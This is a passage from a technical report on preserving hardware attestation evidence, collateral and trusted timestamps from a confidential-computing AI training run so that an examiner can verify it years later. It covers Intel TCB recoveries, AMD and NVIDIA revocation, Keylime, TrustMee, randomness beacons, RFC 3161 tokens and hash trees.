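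Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of evaluation data numbers with the date of each recovery. Beekman advises verifiers to use this list to check that the number in a TCB Info is new enough for their own patching policy. An examiner can use it in much the same way to see that number 20 was the newest on 10 December 2025, so a file with number 18 is valid but wasn't the strictest standard available that day.

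### The correction to number 19

The same number can refer to different content. Intel released number 19 in mid-May 2025 and mistakenly required certain processors to load microcode from the BIOS to get the best status, although microcode loaded later by the operating system should have been enough. Intel called this "over-enforcing" and announced a correction for 8 August 2025. The correction covered two families of Ice Lake server processors and some Coffee Lake models, with other products to follow. Intel kept the number 19 and told operators to obtain new PCK certificates and customers to refresh their stored copies of TCB Info.

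A server of one of these types could have had a worse status in June 2025 than in late August, even though the number and microcode were the same. A developer who archived number 19 in June has a file that contains an error but carries a valid Intel signature. An examiner needs both the file's number and its issue date to know which version was used.

The mistake didn't affect the example run, because its processors don't support TDX and the run began under number 20. But it weakens the assumption that a copy of number 20 downloaded in January 2027 has the same statuses as one from December 2025. The two copies will normally match, but only a copy from the time of the run can confirm that.

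### When Intel stops servicing a processor

Intel also changes the verdict in two stages when it retires a product. After the End of Servicing Updates date, Intel stops providing security updates to the general public, though it may offer them for a fee. The first recovery after that date adds a notice to the processor's TCB Info, under the identifier INTEL-DOC-10000 in Intel's documentation. After the later End of Servicing Lifetime date, Intel stops assessing the product for vulnerabilities. The next recovery adds a different notice, and Intel states that a platform with this notice gets no positive attestation result.

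In both notices, Intel says the bad status will appear after a recovery that follows the retirement date, and at first only to verifiers that request the early release or the newest number. Verifiers that use the standard release will see it later.

This could matter a lot to the examiner in June 2033. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported that Intel would drop SGX in favour of TDX after that generation of server processors. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, added that Intel promises SGX security updates until the early 2030s. The servers in the example need SGX because the Quoting Enclave that signs their TDX attestations is an SGX enclave. If Intel has retired their processors by 2033, the newest TCB Info will give every server of that type a negative status, whether or not its operator missed a patch. Intel will have withdrawn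 the older numbers long before then, so the examiner won't be able to use its service to tell a well-maintained server from a neglected one.

Once Intel retires a processor and stops assessing it, a lack of new advisories no longer suggests that the processor has no new flaws.

### AMD puts the firmware version into the signing key

AMD does not publish a signed list that marks TCB versions as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". Instead, the verifier compares the TCB version in the attestation with a minimum set in its own policy, usually based on AMD's security bulletins. A firmware fix changes the verdict on an old attestation only if someone raises that minimum.

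What changes with an AMD update is the key. The chip derives its VCEK from a built-in secret and the TCB version, and it does so through a chain of one-way functions. In simplified form, with a single component and K_v for the key at version v:

K_(v−1) = H(K_v)

Firmware at version 10 can compute K_10 and, by applying H, K_9 and every older key, but firmware at version 9 can't compute K_10. A signature made with K_10 therefore shows that the firmware was at version 10 or later, as long as nobody has stolen the secrets from which the chip derives its keys. A signature made with K_9 may have come from firmware newer than version 9. Operators use this when they update many servers at once, letting the new firmware sign with the old key until they have fetched certificates for the new one. AMD's report has separate fields for the running version and the version whose key signed the report, and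 an examiner should read both.

Version numbers don't always show whether a chip has a fix. For AMD's security bulletin AMD-SB-3033, the firmware reports the fix through a bit in the attestation's platform information, and one of the firmware packages containing the fix left the boot loader's version number unchanged. Attestations from two servers could therefore show the same boot loader version when only one server has the fix, and a policy that checks only version numbers would accept both. An examiner needs the complete report to check the bit, so a developer who kept only the version numbers and the verdict would have discarded the evidence. In an attestation from before the fix, the bit will be unset, which shows only that the server hadn't reported the fix.

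### NVIDIA withdraws the reference file

When NVIDIA no longer wants customers to rely on a driver or VBIOS version, it can revoke the certificate that signs the version's manifest or put it on hold, as with pre-release drivers. The check then fails because of the certificate's status, even though the GPU's measurements still match the values in the manifest. The verifier doesn't search for the best match among several levels.

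Such a change does not come in separate early and standard releases. A verifier that queries the OCSP service after the revocation gets "revoked" even if the attestation is years older, but the reply includes the time of revocation, which an examiner can compare with the evidence date. The X.509 rules also let an issuer lift a hold, though not a revocation, so the verdict on an old GPU attestation can improve as well as worsen. An examiner who finds a hold in a stored reply from 2026 would want to know what NVIDIA decided afterwards.

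The reason for a revocation matters as much as its date. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate because the driver had a flaw, the manifest still accurately describes that driver, and an examiner can use it to identify the software that ran. If someone stole the signing key, the manifest could be a forgery.

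## What to store while the run is under way

The archive bundle contains everything an examiner needs to check an attestation without the vendors' services. The developer has to start assembling it while the servers are still training, because some items exist only during the run. A measurement log disappears when its virtual machine shuts down, a GPU's own certificates may be lost with the GPU, and a server can't attest afterwards to the state it was in during the run. The developer can download some other collateral after the run ends, for as long as the vendors offer it.

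### The contents of the bundle

| Item | Question it answers in 2033 |
|---|---|
| Raw CPU and GPU attestations, byte for byte | Did genuine hardware sign these measurements? |
| The record hashed into each attestation, and the final checkpoint | Which weights, data and settings does the attestation refer to? |
| Measurement logs | Which programs and files produced the signed register values? |
| Full certificate chains, including those behind TCB Info, manifests and OCSP replies | Does each signing key lead back to a vendor's root? |
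| Revocation lists and OCSP replies | Had the vendor revoked any of the keys by then? |
| Every TCB Info on offer, the Quoting Enclave identity and the list of evaluation numbers | How well patched was the server, and by which of the standards then available? |
| NVIDIA's manifests | Did the GPU's driver and VBIOS match the reference values? |
| Appraisal policy and the developer's own reference values | What did the developer accept at the time? |
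| Source code and build settings of the training program | What did the program do with the weights before hashing them? |
| Source code and binary of the verifier | How did the first check reach its result, and can the examiner repeat it? |

When an attestation contains only a hash of something, the developer should generally store the original. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues give an example from Kata Containers, software that runs containers inside confidential virtual machines. A Kata policy lists the container images, commands and debugging functions that the host may request, and the attestation contains a hash of that policy. The widely used verifier Trustee passes on only the hash. An examiner needs the full text of the policy to find out whether an administrator could have opened a command line on the server.

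Nobody can remove or change a log entry without changing the register value, but *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, warns that any program on the machine can add entries at the end. The security chip that holds the registers Keylime uses doesn't check where an entry came from. The same caution applies to RTMRs, so an examiner has to judge from the early entries whether the software that wrote the later ones was reliable.

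Source code also provides information that the vendor's data lacks. Intel notes that its SGX collateral can't show whether the attested software contains the protections that the status SWHardeningNeeded calls for. Checking this requires the source code and the build settings.

The developer should also run a complete offline check of each day's bundle on the day it is stored, to catch outdated data. In May 2025, Curtis reported in *Azure THIM has expired* that a Microsoft cache of Intel's collateral was still supplying TCB data from 2023. Curtis noticed because live services failed to start. A script that only copies files would have archived the old data without any error, and the mistake might have gone unnoticed until 2033.

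Download scripts and verifiers also go out of date. Scott_R_Intel announced in *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3* that Intel would retire those two versions of its certificate service on 13 May 2026, less than three months after the example run ended. Intel also expects to stop updating the Windows edition of its verification software by the end of 2026. A stored binary may need an equally old operating system to run, which is another reason to keep the source code.

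### Keylime's durable attestation

Keylime works with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores and signs measurements. Keylime's verifier normally checks each machine at regular intervals and overwrites the evidence after each check. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a mode that keeps the evidence, so that someone can repeat the check later and show a third party what state a machine was in.

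The mode stores the attestations with their logs, the policies that applied at each time, and the key registrations. The registrations are necessary because a TPM signs attestations with an attestation key that, for privacy, doesn't identify the chip. A separate endorsement key does, and a Keylime component called the registrar records which attestation key belongs with which endorsement key.

Policies and registrations must be protected from later changes, especially by their authors. A developer who could edit December's policy in March could make a server that failed in December pass on replay. An altered registration could attribute one machine's attestations to another. An ordinary signature doesn't prevent these changes, because the author can sign the new version. Keylime's design therefore also records the signatures in Rekor, a transparency log, which is an append-only record in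 which outsiders can detect later changes. Rekor stores hashes, not full documents, according to a code comment on docs.rs, so the developer still has to store the policies.

A replay then goes as follows:

1. The examiner checks the signature on the registration and looks it up in the log.
2. With the registered attestation key, the examiner checks the TPM's signature on each attestation, and looks for repeated nonces and timer readings that are out of order.
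3. The signed register values serve to check the measurement logs.
4. The examiner retrieves the policy that applied on that date and checks its signature and log entry.
5. The examiner compares the evidence with the policy and reaches a verdict.

The same policy should produce the original verdict. The examiner can also substitute a different policy to see what the verdict would be under it.

Red Hat argues that the attestations don't need an entry in the log. The TPM's signature would reveal any alteration, and replacing an attestation with a copy of an earlier one would repeat an old nonce and an old reading of the TPM's timer, which only counts upwards. This is convincing for altered and substituted attestations, but not for deleted ones. If someone removes the attestation of 10 December, the remaining nonces are still unique and the timer readings still rise, so the examiner will notice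 only if they know how many attestations to expect.

The examiner no longer has to trust Keylime's verifier, which now only collects data, but does have to trust the registrar. If an attacker controlled the registrar and registered a false key, every attestation that depended on that registration would be worthless, and the log would only help the examiner identify which attestations were affected.

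On TDX servers, Intel largely takes over the registrar's role, because it certifies the PCK, which signs the attestation key. But a TDX attestation has no equivalent of the TPM's timer, so the training program has to number its own records.

When Red Hat's article appeared in April 2023, durable attestation was being implemented in Keylime as an experimental option. The code did reach users. openSUSE's *Request 1060357*, which updated that Linux distribution's Keylime package to version 6.5.3, includes most of it and a simple replay command. Keylime's manual for version 7.14.2 still has settings for the storage location, the transparency log and a timestamping authority, but they are empty by default. Fedora, another Linux distribution, packaged the previous release in February 2026. Red Hat had hoped that durable attestation would become the normal way to run Keylime, but it hasn't.

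Keylime is also not ready for the example run. Its security documentation says that it has no specific support for TEEs, although a later openSUSE changelog shows that it has begun to verify AMD SEV-SNP evidence. A developer with TDX servers would probably have to write the recording software and reuse only Keylime's design.

### TrustMee and evidence that comes with its verifier

Keylime stores evidence in open formats, but an examiner has to find a tool that reads them. TrustMee supplies the tool along with the evidence. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues compile a component for each platform to WebAssembly, a portable program format that runs in a sandbox on many kinds of computer. If the developer also attaches the collateral, the component needs no network access, so an examiner can still use it after the vendors' services have closed.

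TrustMee was designed for live checks, and one of its safeguards makes it harder to use with an archive. Each component's signature expires, so that an attacker can't bring back an old version with a known flaw. The signature will probably have expired by 2033, but the examiner can identify the component by its hash and treat it as unsigned, which TrustMee permits under tighter restrictions. The component would also need to check certificates against a date in 2026. Components can get the time from the host program, so the examiner might be able to supply that date without changing the code.

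A more serious difficulty is that the component comes from the developer whose account the examiner is checking. A dishonest developer could supply one that approves everything. TrustMee therefore includes the component's hash in the signed result, and the policy specifies which hashes are acceptable. The examiner needs to get the right hash from someone other than the developer, such as Intel or an independent software project.

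Even a component written in good faith can contain a mistake that nobody knew about in 2026. A second implementation offers some protection. Intel's own library was hard to convert to WebAssembly, so the researchers used an independent one written in Rust, and an examiner with both libraries could compare their results. The published components cover Intel and AMD processors but not NVIDIA's GPUs, so the developer would have to archive the GPU verification code separately.

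### What Intel's retired Attestation Service left behind

A signed verdict is smaller and easier to read than the evidence behind it. Intel's first attestation service has closed, so it is a good test of how well such verdicts last.

Early SGX processors signed attestations with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a scheme in which many processors share one public key. A signature shows that it came from one of these processors, but not which one. *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018) explains that Intel didn't publish these group keys. Customers sent attestations to the Intel Attestation Service, which returned a signed verdict. Intel shut down every version of the service on 2 April 2025.

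Raw EPID attestations are now of little use if nothing else was stored with them. According to Intel's documentation for the attestation service, the processor encrypted the signature, so outsiders can't check it.

Stored verdicts have lasted better. Each contains the date and time, a status such as "OK" or "GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE", and the body of the attestation, with its measurements, security version numbers and 64 bytes of user data. Verdicts from the final version of the service also include the TCB evaluation number that Intel applied. An examiner can still check Intel's signature on all of this with two certificates, one for the key that signed the verdict and one for the authority that certified that key.

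A customer can check a verdict from Intel's service years later only if they saved the signature and certificates along with it. The service sent these in the headers of its web response and the verdict in the body, so a customer who saved only the body has an unsigned document. The signature also covers the exact bytes of the body, so it can't be verified if a program changed the spacing before storing the text. Customers can't rely on Intel for a second copy, because according to a forum notice from Intel, the first version of the service kept verdicts for 90 days and later versions didn't keep them at all.

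An examiner with a complete verdict can conclude that Intel accepted the attestation on that date, and can compare the version numbers with advisories published since. But the verdict omits the processor's original signature. Knauth and colleagues write that the reply includes the original attestation and that third parties can verify it, whereas Intel's documentation specifies the body without the signature. Third parties can verify Intel's signature, but without the processor's they can't repeat Intel's check or test the attestation against keys that Intel revoked later.

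The verdict was therefore the better thing to keep with EPID, but for the example run the raw evidence is better, because anyone who has the collateral can check a TDX attestation without Intel. Intel says that customers' wish to depend less on its infrastructure was a main reason it dropped EPID from newer Xeon Scalable processors. The developer should also keep the verdicts, because they take up little space and one from an outside verifier shows what someone other than the developer concluded at the time.

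### Linking the attestations across failures and repairs

An attestation covers one server at one moment. During a 116-day run, servers will fail, technicians will replace parts, and operators will install updates.

| Event | What changes | What to add to the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine restarts | Registers and logs start afresh | New attestation and log |
| Replacement server | PCK certificate and GPU certificates | Both chains, and the server's registration file |
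| Replacement GPU | GPU certificates | New GPU evidence and chain |
| GPU driver update | GPU measurements | New manifest and policy |
| Microcode update that raises the TCB level | PCK certificate | New certificate |
| TDX module replaced at runtime | The module's version number | Attestations just before and just after |

New attestations alone would leave the examiner with a pile of separate statements. To connect them, the training program can add links to the record that it hashes into each attestation:

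d_n = (n, H(c_n), H(c_start), H(g_n), H(d_(n−1)), hashes of data and configuration, step number)

Here n is the record's number, c_n is the checkpoint just saved, c_start is the checkpoint the program last started from, g_n is the GPU evidence, and d_(n−1) is the previous record. If the model is spread over many servers, each server hashes its own part, and H(c_n) is a hash of the list of those hashes. Including g_n ties the GPUs' signatures to the CPU's.

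Suppose a server fails two hours after the program saved checkpoint 250. The operator brings in a spare, and the program loads checkpoint 250 on all the servers. Before training resumes, the program hashes what it has loaded and puts the hash in a new record. If this hash matches the one in the record for checkpoint 250, nobody changed the weights between saving and loading. The two lost hours of training don't matter, since nothing from them survives in the model.

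Sometimes a developer deliberately goes back to an earlier checkpoint, for instance because training has become unstable. Two records will then name the same starting checkpoint, and the developer should keep the abandoned branch along with the one that led to the final model. The links between records can't prove there were no other branches, because a restarted program gets the previous record from storage the developer controls. A dishonest developer could supply an older record and start a second chain from it. Entering each record promptly in a public log would make a second chain harder to hide.

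### How many attestations, and how much storage

The estimate for the example run rests on these assumptions:

- The developer uses 128 servers with eight GPUs each.
- The program saves a checkpoint every four hours, which makes 696 in 116 days.
- One failure a day forces all the virtual machines to restart. With the first start, that makes 117 starts.
- Every server attests at every checkpoint and every start, and includes evidence from its GPUs.
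- A CPU attestation takes up 7,206 bytes, the size that Sadri Sinaki and colleagues measured for a TDX request without collateral. Collateral adds 21,712 bytes, and the developer stores four sets a day, one for each TCB Info number that Intel may have on offer.
- GPU evidence takes up 20 kilobytes per GPU, a server's log reaches 1 megabyte before each restart, and a record with its lists of hashes takes up 40 kilobytes. These sizes are guesses, as is the failure rate.

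The number of CPU attestations is 128 × (696 + 117) = 104,064.

| Material | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CPU attestations | 104,064 × 7,206 bytes | 0.75 GB |
| GPU evidence | 832,512 × 20 kB | 16.7 GB |
| Measurement logs | 14,976 × 1 MB | 15.0 GB |
| Records | 813 × 40 kB | 0.03 GB |
| Intel collateral | 464 × 21,712 bytes | 0.01 GB |
| Total | | About 32 GB |

The total, which leaves out software images and checkpoints, is less than the size of a single large checkpoint, and storing it would remain affordable even if the guesses were ten times too low. At 500 gigabytes each, all 696 checkpoints would need 348 terabytes, so most developers would delete nearly all of them. The examiner could then still follow the hashes from record to record, but could recompute the hashes only for the checkpoints that survive.

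The frequency of attestation affects total storage more than the size of each item. Keylime's verifier requests evidence every two seconds by default. At that rate, the 128 servers would produce about 641 million CPU attestations, or 4.6 terabytes, not counting GPU evidence. Duplicate files also add up. A TrustMee component is only 3 to 4 megabytes, but attaching a copy to every attestation would take between 312 and 416 gigabytes.

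### Recording a gap

Some attestations will be missing from so long a sequence. Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation* describes an experimental mode in which each machine sends evidence on its own schedule and the verifier checks for missed evidence. If a machine misses five intervals in a row, the verifier refuses its later attestations until it registers again or an administrator intervenes. This is sensible for protecting a network, but it would lengthen a short gap in a training archive. Archive software should record the missed attestation and keep accepting new ones.

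The note should contain enough detail for a stranger to assess it. In this hypothetical entry, the quoting service on one server crashed while training continued:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Missing | Server 37's attestation for checkpoint 435, due on 14 January 2026 at 12:00 |
| Last attestation before the gap | Checkpoint 434, 08:00 |
| First attestation after the gap | Checkpoint 436, 16:00 |
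| Did training continue? | Yes |
| Did the virtual machine restart? | No, same start identifier before and after |
| Cause | Quoting service crashed at 11:52, operator restarted it at 13:10 |
| Supporting files | Service log, and the other 127 servers' attestations for checkpoint 435 |
| Author and time of entry | Operator on duty, 14 January, 16:20 |
| Status | Operator's statement, not attested |

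The training program should put a hash of this entry in its next record, so that nobody can rewrite the explanation later without detection. The hash doesn't prove that the explanation is true. If the operator learns more in February, the correction belongs in a new entry with its own date.

The log's coverage of the gap depends on whether the virtual machine restarted. The start identifier is a random number that the program generates when it starts and includes in every record. If it is the same on both sides of the gap, the registers have been accumulating measurements throughout, and the log from 16:00 also covers the programs that the kernel measured around noon. A restart empties the registers, and the new log contains nothing about the missing hours.

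Even a restart does little harm if the program resumes from a checkpoint whose hash is already in the chain. The damage is much greater if the weights changed during the gap and no attestation covers the change, because every later attestation would then show only that the program continued training from weights of unknown origin. The developer can repair this during the run by repeating the training from the last attested checkpoint. In the example, that takes about four hours of computing for each missed checkpoint, plus the time to redo any training done since.

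## Proving when an attestation was made

Most of the dates in the archive bundle come from the developer. The training program reads the time from the host's clock, the operator types the times into a gap entry, and anyone can change the date on a file. An examiner who doubts the developer's account can't use any of these dates to establish the evidence date.

### Why the attestation has no reliable date of its own

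A TDX attestation doesn't include a time guaranteed by the hardware. Its security version numbers give only an earliest possible date, because an attestation can't be older than the TDX module it reports. They don't give a latest possible date, because an unpatched server keeps signing with its old numbers. A developer could keep such a server, have it attest to a different model in 2030, and pass the result off as an attestation from December 2025.

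A nonce can prove when an attestation was signed, but only to the party that chose the nonce. Suppose an outside auditor sends a random number at 12:01 and receives an attestation containing it at 12:02. The auditor knows that the hardware signed within that minute. Someone examining the attestation in 2033 sees only random-looking bytes, which the auditor could have generated on any day. To date the signature, the examiner has to trust the auditor's notes, or the developer's notes if the developer ran the verifier.

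A nonce also helps establish only when a statement was signed. According to RFC 9334, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the values in a signed statement may be much older than the signature. A server could attest today to weights it finished training last month, unless the training program's source code rules this out.

A nonce in a stored verdict doesn't show that the verifier checked it. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) tested Veraison, an open-source verifier that serves as a reference for others. Veraison issues a fresh nonce for each session and copies it into the signed verdict. But for one type of TPM evidence, it never compared that nonce with the one the chip had signed. Anyone who had recorded a good attestation could submit it again in a later session and receive a positive verdict containing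 the new nonce. After Sokolov added the missing check, an attestation passed in its own session and failed when resubmitted in the next one.

Sokolov used an emulated TPM, but the error was in the verifier, so a real chip would not have prevented it. Sokolov read the source code and found the same omission in Veraison's other TPM scheme, while the schemes for AMD SEV-SNP and two Arm platforms did compare the nonces. Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor proposed a fix that passes the signed nonce to the appraisal policy but doesn't include the policy rule that compares the two nonces. An examiner with a verdict from a verifier with this error should take the nonce from the raw attestation.

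### An earliest and a latest possible time

The developer can give strangers a date they can check by getting outside help with both limits. For the earliest possible time, the training program includes in the signed data a public value that nobody could have predicted. For the latest, the developer sends a hash of the finished attestation to a timestamping authority, which signs a statement of when it received the hash. The examiner can then write

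b ≤ s ≤ g + a

where b is the time at which the public value appeared, s is the unknown time of signing, g is the time in the authority's statement, and a is the stated accuracy of the authority's clock.

In the example run, suppose the program saves checkpoint 225 at 12:00:00 UTC on 10 December 2025. It fetches a public value that appeared at 12:01:00, and the servers sign at 12:01:25. The authority's statement gives 12:01:42, accurate to one second. The examiner can't recover the exact moment of signing but can prove that

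12:01:00 ≤ s ≤ 12:01:43

which leaves an interval of 43 seconds and uses none of the developer's clocks.

The developer's claim determines which limit matters. If the developer claims that the hardware signed the attestation before someone stole a key, the examiner needs the latest time it could have been signed. If the developer claims that a server was still running the approved software on 20 February, the examiner needs the earliest possible time to rule out an older attestation, such as one from 5 February, which would not support the claim.

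The host controls the virtual machine's network connection, so it could supply an old public value or delay the timestamp request. Either would do little harm, because the interval would widen but still contain the true time. Live checks are more vulnerable to delays, and the IETF architecture includes a warning that an attacker who delays shared time markers can get old evidence accepted as fresh.

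### Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes unpredictable values on a schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a design that publishes a "pulse" at regular intervals, for example once a minute. Each pulse contains a new 512-bit random string, an index number, a time and a signature. Anyone can retrieve past pulses. The pulses form a hash chain, so the operator can't replace an old one unnoticed.

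The examiner has to trust that nobody knew the value before it was published. A dishonest operator could generate next month's pulses today and sell them. NIST's design partly defends against this by letting the operator mix in outside values that the public can verify, which proves that the operator didn't compute the pulse before those values existed.

The drand network spreads trust over several organisations. Cloudflare describes it as a group of linked servers that jointly produce each value using threshold cryptography. A minimum number of servers must cooperate, so one dishonest operator can't learn the values early. Its quicknet service, launched on 23 August 2023, publishes a value every three seconds (drand, 2023). With quicknet, the earliest possible time in the example could move from 12:01:00 to about 12:01:20. A program can also include values from both beacons, so that a forger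 would have to predict both.

The developer should store each pulse in full, with its signature and the key or certificates needed to check it. With only a pulse number, the examiner would have to rely on the beacon's website. The pulse format might also change, because *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) is a draft specification that NIST was still working on in January 2025.

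### Fitting everything into 64 bytes

The random string in a NIST pulse is exactly 64 bytes long, so on its own it would fill the field that software can set in a TDX attestation, with no room for the checkpoint. The solution is to add the string, P_n, to the record that the program already hashes for each attestation:

d_n = (record number, hash of checkpoint, other items as before, P_n)

field = SHA-256(d_n) ‖ N

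The SHA-256 hash fills the first 32 bytes of the 64-byte field. The other 32 hold a nonce N from an outside auditor, or zeros if there is no auditor. The examiner recomputes the hash from the stored record, compares it with the first half of the field, and looks up the pulse. Nobody could have computed the hash before the pulse appeared, so the signature must have been made after the pulse.

The GPUs sign their own evidence. The CPU's signature covers a hash of that evidence, which shows that the GPUs signed first but not how long before. If the program derives each GPU's nonce from the same pulse, the pulse also sets the earliest time that GPU could have signed.

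Live systems use similar public values, but some of them are unsuitable for an archive. The draft standard *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes several kinds of shared marker to replace private nonces. One is an increasing counter. Anyone can guess a future number, so a signature that includes a number wasn't necessarily made after that number was issued. Another, the epoclet, combines the time with a code made from a secret key, and was designed to fit the 64-byte limit common in attestation interfaces. An examiner needs the key to check an epoclet, and anyone who has the key can make one for any date.

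### How an RFC 3161 timestamp works

The usual protocol for the latest possible time is RFC 3161. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, specify the exchange as follows:

1. The developer hashes the attestation and sends the authority the hash and the name of the hash algorithm. The request can include a nonce, so that the developer can tell the reply from a recording of an older one.
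2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length for the algorithm. It should refuse algorithms that it doesn't recognise or knows to be weak. It never sees the attestation.
3. The authority signs a timestamp token, which contains the hash, the time, a unique serial number and an identifier for the policy under which the authority works. It must use a key reserved for timestamps, with a certificate that limits the key to that purpose.
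4. The developer checks the signature, hash and nonce, and checks whether anyone has revoked the authority's certificate. The token then goes into the archive bundle.

The authority includes its certificate in the reply only if the request enables an option that is off by default. Without the certificate, the token is easy to check in 2025, when the certificate can still be downloaded, but may be impossible to check in 2033. The developer also needs the rest of the authority's certificate chain and the revocation data from the time of the timestamp.

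The token's accuracy field gives the possible error in seconds or fractions of a second. An authority may leave it out and state the accuracy in its policy instead, in which case the developer should store the policy too. An examiner can tell which of two tokens came first only if the gap between their times exceeds the sum of their margins of error. For example, two tokens one second apart can't be put in order if each is accurate to one second. An authority can avoid this problem by setting a field that guarantees its tokens are always in order.

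The developer must timestamp the signed attestation, not only the data that went into it. Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens*, distinguish timestamping signed data from timestamping unsigned data because a timestamp on unsigned data doesn't show when someone signed it. If the developer had timestamped only the checkpoint's hash in December 2025, someone who stole the attestation key in 2029 could sign a new attestation for that checkpoint and attach the genuine 2025 timestamp token.

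Birkholz and colleagues also print a complete sample token, issued on 29 August 2025 by a free public service called Free TSA. The token has no accuracy field. The certificate for its signing key was valid from 13 March 2016 to 11 March 2026 and expired 12 days after the example run ended. Timestamps therefore have the same expiry problem as attestations, and the developer has to renew them.

### What the authority must be trusted for

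The timestamping authority has to keep its clock right, refuse to backdate tokens and protect its key. A thief with that key could produce tokens for any date, and one who also had a stolen attestation key could forge a complete "2025" attestation in 2031. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can rely on a token signed with a compromised key, even a genuine one, unless other evidence distinguishes it from forgeries. They suggest the authority's own record of the tokens it has issued, or a second token from another authority. A developer can easily arrange the second token in advance, and a forger would then have to compromise both authorities.

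An authority may also revoke its certificate when it retires a key that has not been stolen. If the revocation entry gives a harmless reason, such as the end of the service, earlier tokens remain valid. If it gives no reason, verifiers must treat every token from that key as invalid. The developer could therefore lose a good timestamp because the authority forgot to enter a reason in 2028, which is another reason to have two timestamps.

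### Anchoring the hash in a blockchain

A developer can also publish the hash somewhere so visible that nobody could change it later without others noticing. *MoPS* (Weinert, Demirel and colleagues, 2017) mentions newspapers and bulletin boards as examples and compares this method with timestamping authorities. Publication needs no signing key that someone could steal, but the examiner has to trust that nobody has altered the published copies and that the hash appeared on the claimed date.

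The developer can publish the hash on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin by putting it in a transaction, which a miner then adds to a block. Each block contains the hash of the previous block and takes a lot of computation to produce. A forger who wanted to insert a hash into a block from December 2025 would have to redo the work for that block and every later one, and overtake the rest of the network. The examiner checks that the transaction belongs to the block and that the block belongs to the chain everyone else uses.

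Blockchain dates are less precise. Bitcoin adds a block roughly every ten minutes. The miner sets the block's timestamp, and the network accepts timestamps up to two hours ahead of its own clocks or somewhat behind them. An examiner should allow for an error of an hour or two.

| Method | What the examiner has to trust | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamping authority | Its clock, its honesty, its key, the signature algorithm and the hash function | About a second |
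| Newspaper notice | The surviving copies and the hash function | A day |
| Bitcoin | That nobody has rewritten the chain, and the hash function | An hour or two |

Knowing the day an attestation was made would be precise enough for most questions about the example run. The hour matters mainly for attestations made close to an event such as Intel's disclosure on 10 February 2026. It makes sense to use a timestamping authority for precision and a blockchain in case the authority's key is stolen. Both methods would still fail if the hash function broke.

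Weinert and colleagues also describe a notary-like authority that checks the data before signing it with the date. An outside verifier can similarly appraise each attestation and sign a dated verdict. The verifier can catch a faulty attestation while the developer can still make another, but it has to see the attestation, and the examiner has to trust it to appraise the attestation competently as well as date it correctly.

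### One timestamp for a whole batch

The example run produces 104,064 CPU attestations. The developer could request a token for each, but a hash tree lets one token cover many. With attestations A_1 to A_4 from four servers, the program first hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains:

h_1 = H(A_1), h_2 = H(A_2), h_3 = H(A_3), h_4 = H(A_4)

h_12 = H(h_1 ‖ h_2), h_34 = H(h_3 ‖ h_4)

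R = H(h_12 ‖ h_34)

The developer timestamps only the root, R. To prove that A_3 was in the batch, the developer gives the examiner A_3, the hashes h_4 and h_12, and the token. The examiner computes h_3 from A_3, combines it with h_4 to get h_34, and combines h_12 with h_34 to get R. If the result matches the hash in the token, A_3 existed when the authority signed. A different attestation would produce a different root, unless someone had broken the hash function. The examiner does not need the other three attestations.

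The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so for N attestations it contains at most log₂ N hashes, rounded up. For 10,000 attestations, that is at most 14 hashes.

| Attestations in the batch | Hashes in the longest proof | Size with SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 128 | 7 | 224 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 104,064 | 17 | 544 bytes |

Larger batches save tokens but make the dates less precise, because no attestation is timestamped until its batch is full. The example run produces about 900 attestations a day, so a batch of 10,000 would take about 11 days to fill, and its earliest attestations could be dated only to within 11 days instead of 43 seconds. A better choice is one batch of 128 for each checkpoint or start, which takes 813 tokens. At about 5.5 kilobytes each, the size of the Free TSA sample, the tokens would take up less than 5 megabytes.

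The same batch can include the day's TCB Info, revocation lists and OCSP replies, along with the appraisal policy and any gap entries. The token then shows that these files existed at the time, so the developer can't have written the policy afterwards to suit the evidence.

The program should also put each batch's root into the next record. Each record already contains the hash of the previous one, but that hash doesn't cover the signatures the servers later made over the previous record. If the timestamping authority is offline at noon, putting the noon batch's root in the next record lets the 16:00 token cover the noon signatures too. The only loss is that the latest time the signatures could have been made moves four hours later.

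### What a date settles

The examiner can use the December token to show that the hardware signed while the PCK certificate was valid, so the certificate's expiry in 2032 is no reason to suspect a later forgery. Signature standards have their own rules about whether such proof is enough. The token also helps if Intel revokes the certificate in 2030 because someone has extracted the key, since the signature is more than four years older than the revocation. But the thief may have had the key for some time before anyone reported the theft, so the examiner also has to compare the token's date with the likely date of the theft.

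*Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (Fuchs, 2022) uses "forward authenticity" to mean that a later theft of long-term keys doesn't discredit earlier records. This requires recording the evidence well before anyone is likely to steal the keys. The draft replaces nonces with signed timestamps so that a machine can prove its past states. But it was written for TPMs, which have their own timer, and it expired in January 2023 without becoming a standard.

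A date doesn't show that the firmware was sound. The TDX module flaws that Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026 were already present on 10 December. If the host had used one of them that day to falsify an attestation, the authority would still have timestamped it correctly.

A timestamp doesn't reveal whether a second chain of records exists, because the timestamping authority signs any hash it receives and the protocol doesn't require it to publish those hashes.

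## What a public append-only log adds

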